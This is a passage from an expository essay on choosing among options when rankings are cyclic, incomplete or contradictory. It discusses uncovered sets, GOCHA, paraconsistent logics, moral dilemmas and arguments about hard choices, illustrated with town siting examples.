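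An uncovered option beats every other option either directly or through one intermediate option. If someone objects that d beats a, the town can answer that a beats c, and c beats d. The town can't defend site b against a this way, because the only chain from b to a has three steps: b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a.

When each value ranks the options without ties, the uncovered set never includes a dominated option. If a is higher than b on every value, then any value that puts b above c also puts a above c, so a beats everything that b beats. The set may leave out undominated options too. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026), which studies ways of assigning objects to people, includes an assignment that another covers even though none dominates it. In the paper's simulations, the uncovered set often had just two members, though in principle it can grow exponentially.

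If some pairs tie, the definition has to specify how ties count, and different versions permit different options. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) compares several versions. McKelvey's permits every option that is permitted by either of the versions named after Georges Bordes and Donald Gillies, and John Duggan has proposed an even broader one.

Duggan also has a general method for choosing from a cycle, which builds on the result that deleting strict comparisons can only enlarge the maximal set. In one version, we delete comparisons to remove every cycle, but delete none that we could restore without bringing a cycle back. There may be several ways to do this, and the rule admits any option that is unbeaten under at least one of them.

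For the school, deleting only c's win over d leaves the order d, a, b, c. Deleting both wins over c leaves c, d, a, b, and deleting both of d's wins leaves a, b, c, d. These three orders match those for safety, cost and access, respectively. We can also delete a's wins over b and c along with d's win over b, which leaves b, c, d, a, so the rule also allows b. When every pair has a winner, this version always gives the top cycle. It has the same weakness here, because it treats a's unanimous win over b like any win by two values to one.

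### When the comparisons also have gaps

An incomplete ranking can also contain a cycle. Suppose the town drops b and adds a site f that it can't rank against a, c or d. Since a, c and d still form a cycle, maximality permits only f, and it does so only because the town can't rank f against the others.

The political theorist Thomas Schwartz proposed two rules that help here, GETCHA and GOCHA. GETCHA is the top cycle extended to undecided pairs. GOCHA rejects an option only if another option can reach it through a chain of wins but it can't reach that option in return. GOCHA permits all four sites, because nothing reaches f, and a, c and d can reach one another. If the town later judges f worse than a, GOCHA rejects f. If it judges f better than a but still can't rank f against c or d, GOCHA permits only f.

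On a finite menu without a cycle, GOCHA permits the same options as maximality, but GETCHA may permit more. Suppose x beats y, y beats z, and x and z are unranked. Maximality and GOCHA permit only x. GETCHA permits all three, because no smaller group has members that all beat every option outside it. An agent who wants to keep Sen's rule and add a way out of cycles should therefore prefer GOCHA. *Preference-based choice functions* (Hansson 2009) proposes another rule, meant to give reasonable results for every preference relation, including ones that are both incomplete and cyclic.

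In *Preference Structures*, Nishimura and Ok (2018) separate gaps from cycles by giving the agent two rankings. The core ranking contains the comparisons the agent is sure of. It is transitive but may be incomplete. The second ranking records what the agent picks from each pair, including the hard ones, so it is complete but may contain cycles. It must agree with the core ranking wherever the core ranks a pair. If the agent picks x over y and is sure that y is at least as good as z, it must pick x over z. It must also pick x over z if it is sure that x is at least as good as y and picks y over z.

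To choose from a menu, the agent first rejects every option that is worse than another on the core ranking. It then finds the top cycle of the second ranking among the options that remain. The school can use dominance as the core ranking and majority as the second. It first rejects b, and may then choose a, c or d, since they form a cycle. Because the rejections come first, no cycle can bring back an option the agent is sure is worse. Nishimura and Ok prove that this method always permits at least one option on a finite menu, and on a compact one if both rankings are suitably continuous.

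An agent could also let an adviser decide the hard pairs. If the adviser's ranking is complete, transitive and consistent with the core, the agent's pairwise choices contain no cycle of strict betterness, and the agent ends up with the adviser's favourite among the maximal options. The town's pairwise choices ran in a circle when it used cost as a secondary criterion for its housing plans. Plan X dominated plan C but cost more, so ranking them by cost contradicted a comparison the town was sure about. Nishimura and Ok's conditions exclude this case.

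Their method needs an answer for every pair. For site f, the town would have to say which site it would pick if forced to choose between f and each of the others. If it sometimes picks f and sometimes a, the two are equal in the second ranking, and only the core shows that the town can't rank them.

### What the repairs cost

All of these rules give up some consistency between menus. The table shows which rules always satisfy each of three forms of consistency, assuming that no value ranks two options equally and that every pair of options has a majority winner.

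| Rule | School sites permitted | Can permit a dominated option? | Permitted options stay permitted when others are removed | An option permitted from two menus stays permitted when they are combined | Removing rejected options changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | a, b, c, d | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Uncovered set | a, c, d | no | no | yes | no |
| Dominance, then top cycle | a, c, d | no | no | no | yes |
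| Dominance alone | a, c, d | no | yes | yes | yes |

No rule that follows the majority on pairs can avoid the first kind of inconsistency. Whichever site the rule permits from a, c and d, a majority prefers one of the other two. If the town removes the remaining site, the rule rejects the site it permitted before.

Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, think it is more promising to look for consistency in the whole set of permitted options. They ask that the set stay the same when rejected options are removed, and that a set permitted from each of two menus also be the set permitted from the two menus combined. The top cycle meets both conditions. GOCHA fails the first. When x beats y, y beats z, and x and z are unranked, GOCHA rejects y and z, but if y is removed, z becomes permitted.

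Scoring rules, which award points for each place in a ranking, always fail the first condition too. Under the earlier points system, school site a won with 6 points. If the town removes b, the worst of the four sites, and awards 2, 1 and 0 points for the remaining places, then a, c and d tie with 3 points each.

The uncovered set can go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose a's win over b is no longer unanimous, and a new site e beats a but loses to b, c and d. Then a doesn't cover b, because b beats e and a does not. Site d covers e, so the uncovered set is a, b, c and d. If the town then removes e, which it had already rejected, b becomes inadmissible again.

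When some pairs are undecided, an uncovered set may even reject an option that it permits from two smaller menus. *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions*, a 2016 paper on multi-criteria choice, has an example with six options in which b beats c, d and f, and e beats only d and f. The paper's version of covering doesn't require b to beat e, so b covers e, and e is rejected from the full menu. But e is permitted from a, b, d and e, where b and e each beat only d, and from c, e and f, which form a cycle.

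Nishimura and Ok give a similar case for their own method. An agent is sure that p is better than q and that r is better than s. It also picks both p and r over t, and treats all other pairs as equal. From p, s and t, the method permits t, because t ties with s and s ties with p. From r, q and t, it permits t because t ties with q and q ties with r. When the agent combines the menus, p eliminates q and r eliminates s. With those ties gone, t loses to p and r.

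### Withdrawing the contested comparisons

Only dominance keeps every form of consistency in the table, which is a strong argument for the other remedy. The town can withdraw each majority verdict that some value opposes, instead of choosing a rule to cope with the cycle. Only a's win over b then remains, so the town may choose a, c or d.

The town has to choose carefully which comparisons to withdraw. If it withdrew only the four that form the cycle, it would give up a's win over b, which no value opposes, but keep a's win over c and d's win over b, each of which one value opposes. Only a and d would then be admissible. Withdrawing only c's win over d would also break the cycle, and would leave d as the sole winner. But d's win over a has the same support as c's win over d, two values to one, so the town would need a reason to give up one rather than the other.

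The remedy makes most sense if the town adopted majority rule just to get an answer. It then has no reason to insist that b is better than c merely because b does better on two of its three values. Two minor values may not outweigh one major one, and a slight advantage on two values may not make up for a disaster on the third. But if the town has considered each pair carefully and still stands by every verdict, withdrawing some of them would misstate what it thinks. A rule such as Nishimura and Ok's then fits better, unless, as some philosophers hold, a choice from a cycle needs no repair to be justified.

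Requiring dominance may also rule out useful comparisons when there is no cycle. If one site ranked first on safety and cost but last on access, it would beat every other site by majority but dominate none of them, so the town could no longer use its values to prefer that site.

Sakamoto presses this objection. He argues that accepting incompleteness, a remedy he attributes to Sen, amounts to giving everyone a veto. If even one person can't compare two outcomes, the outcomes can't be ranked, however many other people are better off in one of them. He proves that something like this must happen if a ranking has no cycles, treats people impartially and doesn't compare how much different people gain or lose. He thinks such a ranking would be almost no help with many of the questions for which economists want one.

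A pluralist does not have to accept the last of those conditions in every case. If the town can limit the weights on its values to a range, it can overrule a value that has little at stake without creating a cycle, because every comparison it makes agrees with the totals under any single weight in that range. This works because the town has a score for every plan on every value. The planner comparing the six lives has no common score for the two engineering degrees, and would have to find a way to compare them before weighting could help.

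## Do contradictory value judgements leave anything permitted?

Some choosers contradict themselves, though a circle of comparisons alone isn't a contradiction. Suppose a town asks two panels, one of residents and one of planners, where to put a library, and commits to accepting both panels' conclusions. The residents conclude that site x is better than site y, and the planners conclude that y is better than x. Both panels conclude that x and y are each better than site z. If y is better than x, then x is not better than y, so the town has accepted both that x is better than y and that it isn't.

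Logicians call a comparison like this a glut, because there is reason both to affirm it and to deny it. A gap is a comparison that there is no reason to affirm or deny.

Conflicting values don't always produce gluts. A town might find that plan A is better for housing and plan B is better for wildlife. If it ranks by dominance, neither value alone can settle which plan is better overall, so the town has no grounds for ranking either plan above the other. This is a gap. The town would have a glut if it treated each value as enough to settle the question, because each plan would then count as better overall than the other.

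### Why classical logic cannot hold both judgements

In classical logic, the kind most textbooks teach, the town could use its two judgements to prove anything at all:

1. x is better than y, according to the residents.
2. So either x is better than y or z is the best site, since an "either … or" statement is true if one of its parts is.
3. x is not better than y, according to the planners.
4. So z is the best site, because step 3 rules out the only other possibility.

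*Arguing Ecosystem Values with Paraconsistent Logics* (Afanador, 2019) gives a case from the páramo, a high moorland. More farmland is desirable there, but farms need more water, and the moor supplies more water only if some land is taken out of farming. People reasoning about the moor therefore end up both affirming and denying that farming should expand. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so they could also conclude that the moor is suitable for sport.

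A paraconsistent logic blocks the argument at step 4. If "x is better than y" can be both true and false, then it can be true despite step 3 and can still make the "either … or" statement true, so nothing follows about z.

The logician Nuel Belnap developed a logic of this kind in the 1970s for computers that answer questions from a database, where two sources may have entered conflicting facts. It has four truth values:

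| Value | Reasons for the statement | Reasons against it |
|---|---|---|
| True | yes | no |
| False | no | yes |
| Both (a glut) | yes | yes |
| Neither (a gap) | no | no |

In this use, Belnap's values describe the reasons the town has. "Both" means that two reports disagree about whether x is better than y, not that x really is and isn't better. Dialetheists hold that some contradictions are true, and Afanador wants a dialetheic logic for valuing ecosystems, although he leaves a working version for later. The town can use Belnap's values without accepting true contradictions, since it only has to represent the disagreement.

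### Building preferences from reasons for and against

A reason against one option may not be a reason for its rival. Fortemps and Słowiński illustrate this in *A Graded Quadrivalent Logic for Ordinal Preference Modelling* with the choice of a government minister. If one candidate lacks a skill, that counts in favour of a rival who has it. But a candidate's enemies may not be friends of any rival. They will be unhappy if that candidate gets the post, and otherwise their hostility makes no difference. So for each pair of candidates there are four questions: what supports "a is at least as good as b", what counts against it, and the same two questions about "b is at least as good as a".

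In *A new axiomatic foundation of the partial comparability theory*, Tsoukiàs and Vincke use the answers to define preference relations. Each of the two statements has one of four values, giving 16 combinations. Twelve of these form six mirror-image pairs that differ only in which option comes first, so there are ten distinct relations. With only true and false, there would be three: preference, indifference and incomparability. The table shows the ten, with mirror images left blank.

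| "x is at least as good as y" | "y is at least as good as x" is true | … is both | … is neither | … is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | indifference | semi-indifference | semi-preference | strict preference |
| Both | | weak indifference | semi-weak preference | weak preference |
| Neither | | | weak incomparability | semi-incomparability |
| False | | | | incomparability |

They test this on an example in which five examiners each partly rank five job candidates, a to e. The claim "x is at least as good as y" has support if at least three examiners agree with it, and opposition if at least two strictly prefer y. We can work out from these thresholds and the published results how the examiners must have divided on three of the pairs.

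| Pair | How the examiners divided | Each "at least as good as" statement |
|---|---|---|
| a and d | two prefer a, two prefer d, one thinks them equal | both |
| b and e | two prefer b, two prefer e, one can't compare them | false |
| b and c | at most one prefers each, and at least two can't compare them | neither |

A yes-or-no version of the rule, which requires enough support and too little opposition, makes all three pairs incomparable. The four values distinguish the first two pairs, where the examiners disagree, from the third, where they know too little. Disagreement doesn't always produce a glut, however. Tsoukiàs and Vincke describe b and e as in strong conflict, but neither statement about them has enough support, so both are simply false. This pair differs from a and d only in one examiner's opinion. Whether a conflict counts as a glut therefore depends partly on where the chooser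 sets the thresholds.

### Ranking options when reasons conflict

Tsoukiàs and Vincke don't rank the five candidates, and say that this would take a further procedure. Fortemps and Słowiński supply one. They give each reason a strength between 0 and 1, and only the strongest reason on each side counts. A statement is true to the extent that the reasons for it are strong and the reasons against it are weak, and false to the extent that the opposite holds. The procedure then has three steps:

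1. For each option, list how true it is that the option is at least as good as each rival, and how false it is that each rival is at least as good as the option.
2. Rank the options by the lowest number on their lists, and break ties by the next lowest, and so on.
3. If two options still tie, put the one with less contradiction first, or the one with less ignorance.

For the library, site x scores 1 twice against z and 0 twice against y. Site y gets the same scores, and z gets only zeros. The procedure therefore ranks x and y joint first and z last.

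Fortemps and Słowiński compare their method to advice that Ignatius of Loyola gave in 1548 on whether to accept an office. He recommended listing the advantages and disadvantages of accepting it, then those of declining it. Their main worked example, in which three party presidents rank five possible ministers, is less useful than the method. The candidate whom all three consider least competent and most divisive comes last, but the order of the other four isn't reliable. According to the published figures, two thirds of the presidents find candidate a more divisive than candidate b, and two thirds find b more divisive than a, which is impossible.

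The method doesn't distinguish between two reasons for doubting a comparison. A person may be unsure of the exact weights to use, or may accept several viewpoints that disagree. Greco and Słowiński (2024), in *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding*, use seven truth values to separate these reasons. In their example, a dean compares five students from three perspectives. One weighs all subjects equally, a moderate one gives each science 30% and each humanities subject 20%, and a science-heavy one gives them 40% and 10%.

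| Student | Maths | Physics | Literature | Philosophy | Equal | Moderate | Science-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 80 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 72.5 | 75 | 80 |
| S2 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| S3 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 76 |
| S4 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 75 | 78 | 84 |
| S5 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 75 | 76 | 78 |

The dean then lets each weight vary by up to 15% of its value. Within a perspective, "S1 is at least as good as S5" is true if it holds for all the weights in that range, false if it fails for all of them, and otherwise unknown. Combining the perspectives gives the seven values:

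| Value | Verdicts from the three perspectives |
|---|---|
| True | all true |
| Sometimes true | some true, the rest unknown |
| Unknown | all unknown |
| Contradictory | some true, the rest false |
| Fully contradictory | one true, one false, one unknown |
| Sometimes false | some false, the rest unknown |
| False | all false |

Merging "true" with "sometimes true", "false" with "sometimes false", and the two contradictory values with each other gives back Belnap's four values. S1 and S5 are a fully contradictory pair. S5 is ahead with equal weights, S1 is ahead with the science-heavy weights, and the moderate verdict depends on the exact weights.

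To rank the students, the dean awards points for favourable comparisons and deducts them for unfavourable ones, with half as many for "sometimes true" and "sometimes false". This gives the order S4, S5, S1, S2, S3. At this stage, unknown comparisons (gaps) and contradictory ones (gluts) all score zero. S5 finishes above S1 only because S4 beats S5 less decisively than it beats S1. If S4 withdrew, S5 and S1 would tie.

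### From contradictory comparisons to an admissible set

A ranking doesn't tell the town which options it may choose. For that, the town needs a rule about which comparisons are strong enough to reject an option:

- A harsh rule rejects an option if there is any reason to judge another option better, even if there is also a reason to deny it.
- A lenient rule rejects an option only if there is a reason to judge another option better and no reason to deny it.

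The harsh rule leaves the town with no site for its library. It rejects x because the planners judge y better, y because the residents judge x better, and z because both panels judge x and y better than z. The lenient rule permits x and y. It disregards the comparison between them because the two panels contradict each other, but it still rejects z.

One option is plainly better than another when there is a reason to judge it better and no reason to deny that it is. If the menu is finite and the "plainly better" relation has no cycles, the lenient rule always permits at least one option. This follows from Sen's existence theorem, with "plainly better" in place of "strictly better", and not from the logic itself. If both panels agreed on a cycle, with P better than Q, Q better than R, and R better than P, the lenient rule would reject all three, although none of the comparisons is a glut.

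The same theorem explains why the harsh rule fails for the library. Under that rule, x counts as better than y and y as better than x, which is a cycle of two options. If the planners had instead reported that x and y are equally good, the glut would be one-sided. The town would still have a reason to affirm and a reason to deny that x is better, but no reason to judge y better. The harsh rule would then leave x admissible. So a contradiction empties the harsh rule's admissible set only when it helps to complete a cycle.

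The lenient rule rejects an option on fewer grounds than the harsh rule, so it permits everything the harsh rule permits and often more. Among the dean's students, S4 is plainly better than all the others if "sometimes true" counts as true, and both rules choose S4. If S4 withdraws, S1, S5 and S3 are in the same position as x, y and z. The harsh rule then permits nobody, while the lenient rule permits S1 and S5. It rejects S2 because S5 is plainly better. If the dean counts a comparison as plain only when all three perspectives support it, S2 is permitted too, because S5 and S2 tie when all subjects have equal weight, and small changes to the weights can put either ahead.

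None of the five job candidates is plainly better than another, or strictly preferred in Tsoukiàs and Vincke's sense, so the lenient rule permits all five and gives no guidance. The harsh rule permits only e. It rejects a because there is a case for d over a, even though the examiners judged a and e equally good.

The lenient rule is also easy to exploit. Suppose the owner of site z pays for a report that finds z as good as x and y. The report gives the town a reason to deny that x and y are better, so z becomes admissible. The town can prevent this by requiring a minimum strength for a reason, as Fortemps and Słowiński's method would allow, but it then has to choose that minimum.

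A town might instead choose the top option in a ranking, but this can go wrong too. Suppose p is plainly better than q, q is plainly better than r and s, and nothing is known about how p compares with r or s. Fortemps and Słowiński's procedure ranks q above p, because q has more comparisons in its favour. The town would then choose q even though p is plainly better. It can avoid this by applying the lenient rule first and ranking only the options that remain.

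The harsh rule may suit cases in which any credible warning should rule out an option. But if the town can leave the site empty, it should compare that option with x and y. Otherwise it may reject two good sites and end up with something worse than either.

### When duties conflict

Duties can conflict in the same way. Suppose a town has promised the same piece of land to a school and a clinic, but could also use it for a car park. Whichever it builds, it will break at least one promise.

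Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, distinguishes obligation dilemmas, in which more than one act is obligatory, from prohibition dilemmas, in which no available act is permissible. He thinks the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas. Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, explains that this depends on what "obligatory" means. In the strong sense, an act is obligatory if it is permissible and no alternative is. Two incompatible acts can't both be obligatory in this sense, because each would make the other impermissible. In the weak sense, an act is obligatory if no alternative is permissible. When every act is forbidden, every act is therefore weakly obligatory, so weak obligation doesn't help anyone choose between them.

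Whether every act can be forbidden depends on the standard that acts have to meet. The philosopher Earl Conee argued that morality requires an act only if the person does it in all the morally best lives open to them. Two incompatible acts can't both be part of all those lives, so on this view dilemmas are impossible. Vallentyne replies that defenders of dilemmas don't judge acts only by comparing them with the alternatives. A club could absolutely forbid its members to break promises, and a member who made two conflicting promises would then have no permissible act. Such rules may be unwise, but they are coherent. The two kinds of standard differ in the same way as a fixed threshold, which every option can fail to meet, and maximality, which rules out an option only when another is better. Vallentyne concludes that we can't tell by logic alone which kind morality uses.

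We can adapt the two rules to the town's promises. Under a harsh rule, an act is impermissible if any duty forbids it, which rules out the school, the clinic and the car park. Under a lenient rule, an act is impermissible if some duty forbids it and none requires it. This permits the school and the clinic, because a promise requires each of them, but still rules out the car park.

The lenient rule works only if "requires" refers to duties the town actually has, such as keeping its promises. If "requires" meant weak obligation, and the harsh rule had already forbidden all three acts, the car park would count as required too, and the lenient rule would permit everything.

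Even with that restriction, the lenient rule can leave nothing permitted. Suppose a town has three ways to use a site, and each breaks a different absolute rule. One fells a protected wood, one demolishes a listed building and one pollutes a river. If no duty requires any of them, all three are forbidden. The town can then choose only by asking which violation is least bad, which replaces the absolute standard with a comparative one.

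None of this applies to someone who merely doesn't know what is right, a situation that *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) calls an epistemic dilemma. Any act that person chooses might be wrong, but there may still be one that isn't, whereas in a genuine dilemma every act would be wrong.

### What conflict-tolerant logics settle

Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory has no genuine dilemmas. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, suggests that they feared inconsistency, and says that Ruth Barcan Marcus showed this fear to be unfounded. On her definition, a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. A lawyer's duties to keep a client's secrets and to be honest with the court are consistent in this sense, since they wouldn't conflict if clients never lied under oath. But as McConnell observes, this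 doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied under oath. He thinks the real problem is that the rules fail to guide action. A theory can fail in this way by recommending nothing, or by recommending acts that can't be done together.

McConnell also points out that a theory can avoid dilemmas for each person and still give different people obligations that they can't all meet. Suppose two parents have each promised a child the last doll in the only shop that sells it, and neither knows about the other. A utilitarian who goes by foreseeable consequences may have to say that each parent ought to buy the doll. Each parent has a permissible act, but only one of them can buy the doll. So these conflicts can arise even in a theory that puts all values on one scale.

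For a single agent, a dilemma contradicts two common principles taken together. If the town ought to build the school and ought to build the clinic, then it ought to build both, according to a principle called agglomeration. But it can't build both, and "ought" implies "can", so it is false that it ought to build both. According to *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, most defenders of dilemmas reject agglomeration, and only a few are willing to give up "ought implies can". Bohse (2005), in *A Paraconsistent Solution to the Problem of Moral Dilemmas*, argues that we can give up neither the dilemmas nor the principles. If so, the contradiction is real, and we need a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement.

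Standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, makes conflicts of this kind impossible, as Goble (2009), in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'*, notes. Simply allowing them isn't enough, because the remaining principles would then make everything obligatory:

1. The town ought to build the school, and it also ought not to, because it ought to build the clinic.
2. By agglomeration, it ought to both build the school and not build it.
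3. In classical logic, a contradiction entails everything, including that the town builds a car park.
4. By a principle called inheritance, whatever follows from what the town ought to do is also something it ought to do. So it ought to build a car park.

Conflict-tolerant logics block this argument at different steps. Newton da Costa and Walter Carnielli use a paraconsistent logic, which blocks step 3. Some of Lou Goble's logics drop agglomeration, which blocks step 2, and others restrict inheritance, which blocks step 4. John Horty treats duties as default rules. He collects them into the largest groups that the agent can fulfil together, so the promise to the school goes into one group and the promise to the clinic into another. On one version of his approach, the town ought to do whatever at least one group requires, while on another it ought to do only what every group requires, which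 is to build either the school or the clinic.

These logics stop the two promises from creating a duty to build a car park, but they don't by themselves determine whether the town may build the school. If an act is permitted only when there is no duty to do otherwise, neither the school nor the clinic is permitted. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, point out that anyone designing a logic for legal reasoning has to choose whether conflicting norms can give rise to permissions.

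In *Moral conflict and its structure*, Brink (1994) argues, in effect, that contradictory value judgements do leave something permitted. He accepts that some conflicts have no solution, but says the agent's only overall obligation is then to satisfy one side or the other. The town may therefore build the school or the clinic but not the car park, as under the lenient rule. Defenders of dilemmas may object that this excuses the town's broken promise too easily, but the town can owe the disappointed party an apology or compensation without having acted impermissibly. Brink's answer is more useful to someone who has to act, though someone with an absolute standard could reject it without contradicting themselves.

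### Priest's case for rational dilemmas

Graham Priest, the best-known dialetheist, argues that rationality can make incompatible demands, as morality does in a moral dilemma. One of his cases is the sentence "It is irrational to believe this sentence." Anyone who believes it believes something they consider irrational to believe. That seems irrational, so the sentence appears to be true. But this reasoning is an argument for the sentence, and it is rational to believe what a good argument has established. So we seem to be rationally required both to believe the sentence and not to believe it.

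Another case is Newcomb's problem. A person may take a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a small sum. A highly reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would leave the open box. People who take just the closed box almost always end up richer. But the contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both always gives the person more than taking just the closed one would. Priest thinks that both arguments are good and that the person is rationally required to do two incompatible things.

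Most decision theorists think that one of the two arguments is mistaken, although they disagree about which. A critic can deny that the self-referring sentence makes a genuine claim. Priest's conclusion therefore depends on there being no such fault. Even if he is right, these dilemmas don't come from having several values. The person facing Newcomb's problem cares only about money, so a monist would have the same difficulty.

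### When a glut should guide choice differently from a gap

Under the lenient rule, the town may choose x or y today, but not z, whether x and y form a gap or a glut. The distinction affects what the town should do if it has time to find out more.

New reasons can fill a gap, since a single reason for x makes it true that x is better. But adding reasons can never remove a glut, because the reason for and the reason against both remain. In Fortemps and Słowiński's method, too, a new argument can strengthen the case on either side but never weaken it. New reasons can also turn a plain comparison into a glut, and the lenient rule may then permit an option it had rejected. To resolve a glut, the town has to find a fault in one of the reasons or decide which has more authority.

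So a town with a gap should usually look for more information, while a town with a glut should re-examine what it has. If the residents and planners disagree because the planners used an old map, correcting the map may settle the matter, but a third panel might only add another opinion. But a new fact sometimes resolves a glut by undermining one of the reasons. In Afanador's example, people who care most about farm yields oppose restoring the moor until they learn that restoration increases the water supply, which raises yields. They then have a reason to support it too.

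S1 scored 10 more than S5 in physics, S5 scored 20 more than S1 in literature, and their other marks are the same. S1 is therefore ahead only if physics counts for more than twice as much as literature. To rank them, the dean has to make a value judgement about how much each subject should count, because testing the students again won't settle the question if the marks are accurate.

It isn't always clear which kind of case someone is in. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between joining the forces fighting Germany and staying with his mother, who depended on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out two views of his difficulty. One is that he ought to fight if he would make a real difference to the war and stay if he wouldn't, but he doesn't know which is true, so it would help him to find out what he could do as a soldier.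 The other is that the two duties are equally weighty, so he would still have both even if he found out.

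## Is being unbeaten enough to justify a choice?

Sen's rule lets the town build any plan that no other available plan beats, so it may build A, B or C. The town can accept that the rule always permits at least one plan and still ask why it should follow the rule. A rule that permitted every plan would also always leave the town an option, but that would be no reason to build D.

In *Optimization and Beyond*, Jitendranath (2024) distinguishes whether a rule can select an option when none is best from whether that selection is justified. He accepts that such rules exist for both incomplete rankings and cycles. But he argues that choosing any option from a top cycle is justified, while choosing any maximal (unbeaten) option is not when the options are unranked. He calls a menu from which no choice can be justified a hard choice, so in his terms incompleteness, unlike cycles, creates hard choices.

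### Sophie's Choice

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, an SS doctor at Auschwitz tells Sophie that she must choose which one of her two children will live. Jitendranath treats this as a clear case of a hard choice and assumes that the two rescues are unranked. Both are then maximal, so Sen's rule implies that Sophie has a justified choice. He finds this so counterintuitive that he counts it against the rule.

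But suppose Sophie thinks that saving one child would be exactly as good as saving the other. Both rescues are then best, and Jitendranath holds that a best option is always justified, so on his view her choice would not be hard. Yet her situation would be just as terrible. The horror of the case therefore can't depend on incompleteness, so the case is poor evidence about what incompleteness does.

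*Choice functions and hard choices*, an earlier paper he co-wrote (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2021), explains the case differently. It names two sources of hard choices. Sometimes every option is unacceptable, as in Sophie's case, and sometimes the values are incommensurable, as in Raz's example of a choice between two successful careers. If Sophie's choice is hard because both options are unacceptable, she is like a town whose plans all fall below a fixed threshold. Her case then implies nothing about someone choosing between two good careers.

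### Adding options one at a time

Jitendranath's second argument is a proof that three claims can't all be true:

- **Hard choices exist.** There is at least one menu from which no choice can be justified.
- **Existence of Reasons for Choice.** Suppose a menu isn't hard, and a new option doesn't form a hard pair with any option that the agent could justify choosing from it. Then adding the new option doesn't make the menu hard.
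- **Sen's rule.** A menu that has a maximal option isn't hard.

He supports the second claim with a medical example. A doctor concludes that her patient has tuberculosis, and a nurse asks whether it might be COVID-19 instead. If the doctor can decide between the two diagnoses, the question shouldn't leave her without a justified way to proceed.

The proof builds up a menu one option at a time:

1. A menu containing only plan A has a maximal option, so by Sen's rule it isn't hard.
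2. Add plan B. Neither plan beats the other, so both are maximal and the pair isn't hard.
3. Add plan C. It forms a pair with A and a pair with B, and each pair has a maximal option, so neither pair is hard. By the second claim, the menu of A, B and C isn't hard either.
4. Every pair has a maximal option, because two options can't each be strictly better than the other. The town can therefore keep adding plans without ever making the menu hard, which contradicts the first claim.

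The second claim isn't needed for these plans, because A, B and C are all maximal and Sen's rule already covers the full menu. The claim matters only when the finished menu has no maximal option, which on a finite menu requires a cycle. In the earlier cycle, P is better than Q, Q is better than R, and R is better than P. No pair among them is hard, so the second claim implies that the menu of all three isn't hard, although Sen's rule permits none of them.

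A defender of Sen who thinks a cycle leaves nothing to choose can therefore reject the second claim, using P, Q and R as the counterexample. The doctor's case doesn't count against this reply unless COVID-19 loses in turn to a diagnosis she has already ruled out. A defender whose rankings never form cycles can instead deny that any finite menu is hard. Jitendranath objects that such a denial, without decisive reasons, begs the question. But if the ranking has no cycles, saying that a hard choice exists is the same as saying that Sen's rule is wrong, so assuming that one exists begs the question too. The proof is valid, but the case against Sen still depends on examples such as Sophie's.

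### Choosing from a cycle

Jitendranath defends choosing from a cycle using the principle that a best option is justified, expansion consistency, and a new condition that he calls property κ. Under property κ, if x is a justified choice from a menu, and y is a justified choice when x is the only alternative, then y is also a justified choice from the menu with y added. For example, a student might be justified in choosing economics from all the social sciences, and in choosing philosophy if economics were the only alternative. By κ, the student would then be justified in choosing philosophy when it is added to the social sciences.

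In the cycle, Q is the best of Q and R, and P is the best of P and Q. κ then implies that P is a justified choice from all three. The same reasoning justifies Q and R if we start elsewhere in the cycle.

κ compares the new option with only one member of the menu, so it does not take into account that R beats P. With the four school sites, the same steps justify building at site b, even though site a dominates it.

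Jitendranath thinks his rule has no counterintuitive results, because he finds no straightforward cyclic case to test it on. He discusses Larry Temkin's series of painful lives, which starts with two years of excruciating torture. Each later life has slightly milder pain for twice as long, and the last has millions of years of something like a hangnail. Temkin judges each life better than the next but the last better than the first. John Broome replies that our intuitions about such large numbers are unreliable, and Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve think the example contains a mathematical mistake. School site b involves no large numbers, and its cycle follows directly from majority rule.

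If the town chooses plan P, a critic can object that the town itself thinks plan R is better. Nobody can make that objection to plan A, because the town doesn't think any other available plan is better than A. It would be strange if choosing P were justified and choosing A were not.

### Choice functions that may select nothing

Economists usually define a choice function as a rule that selects at least one option from every menu. Van Hees and colleagues let it select none, and call a menu hard when that happens. They still require it to select an option that is the only one on the menu. They infer preferences from choices between two options, so x is at least as good as y if the function selects x when only x and y are available.

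The rule of maximally dominant choice selects every option that is at least as good as all the others, or nothing if there is no such option. Top-cycle choice selects every option that can be linked to each of the others by a chain of options, each at least as good as the next, and it also selects nothing if no option qualifies.

Both rules satisfy a condition called γ+. Suppose the function selects x from a menu that also contains y, and selects y from a second menu. It must then select x from the two menus combined. Property κ is the special case in which the first menu contains only x and y. Each rule is the only one that satisfies γ+ together with one further condition:

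| Rule | Further condition | From plans A, B, C and D | From P, Q and R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximally dominant choice | α: removing other options never makes a selected option unselected | nothing | cannot arise, because the two conditions make preferences transitive |
| Top-cycle choice | ρ: if no member of one group is ever selected in a pair with a member of another, nothing from the first group is selected when the groups are combined | nothing | P, Q and R |

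The first result is a theorem by the economist Georgios Gerasimou, and the second is by van Hees and colleagues, who also split γ+ into weaker conditions. One of these, β, requires that options selected together from a menu either both stay selected or both drop out when the menu grows. Others guarantee that the function selects something when certain menus are combined. One of them applies when two menus lead to the same selection.

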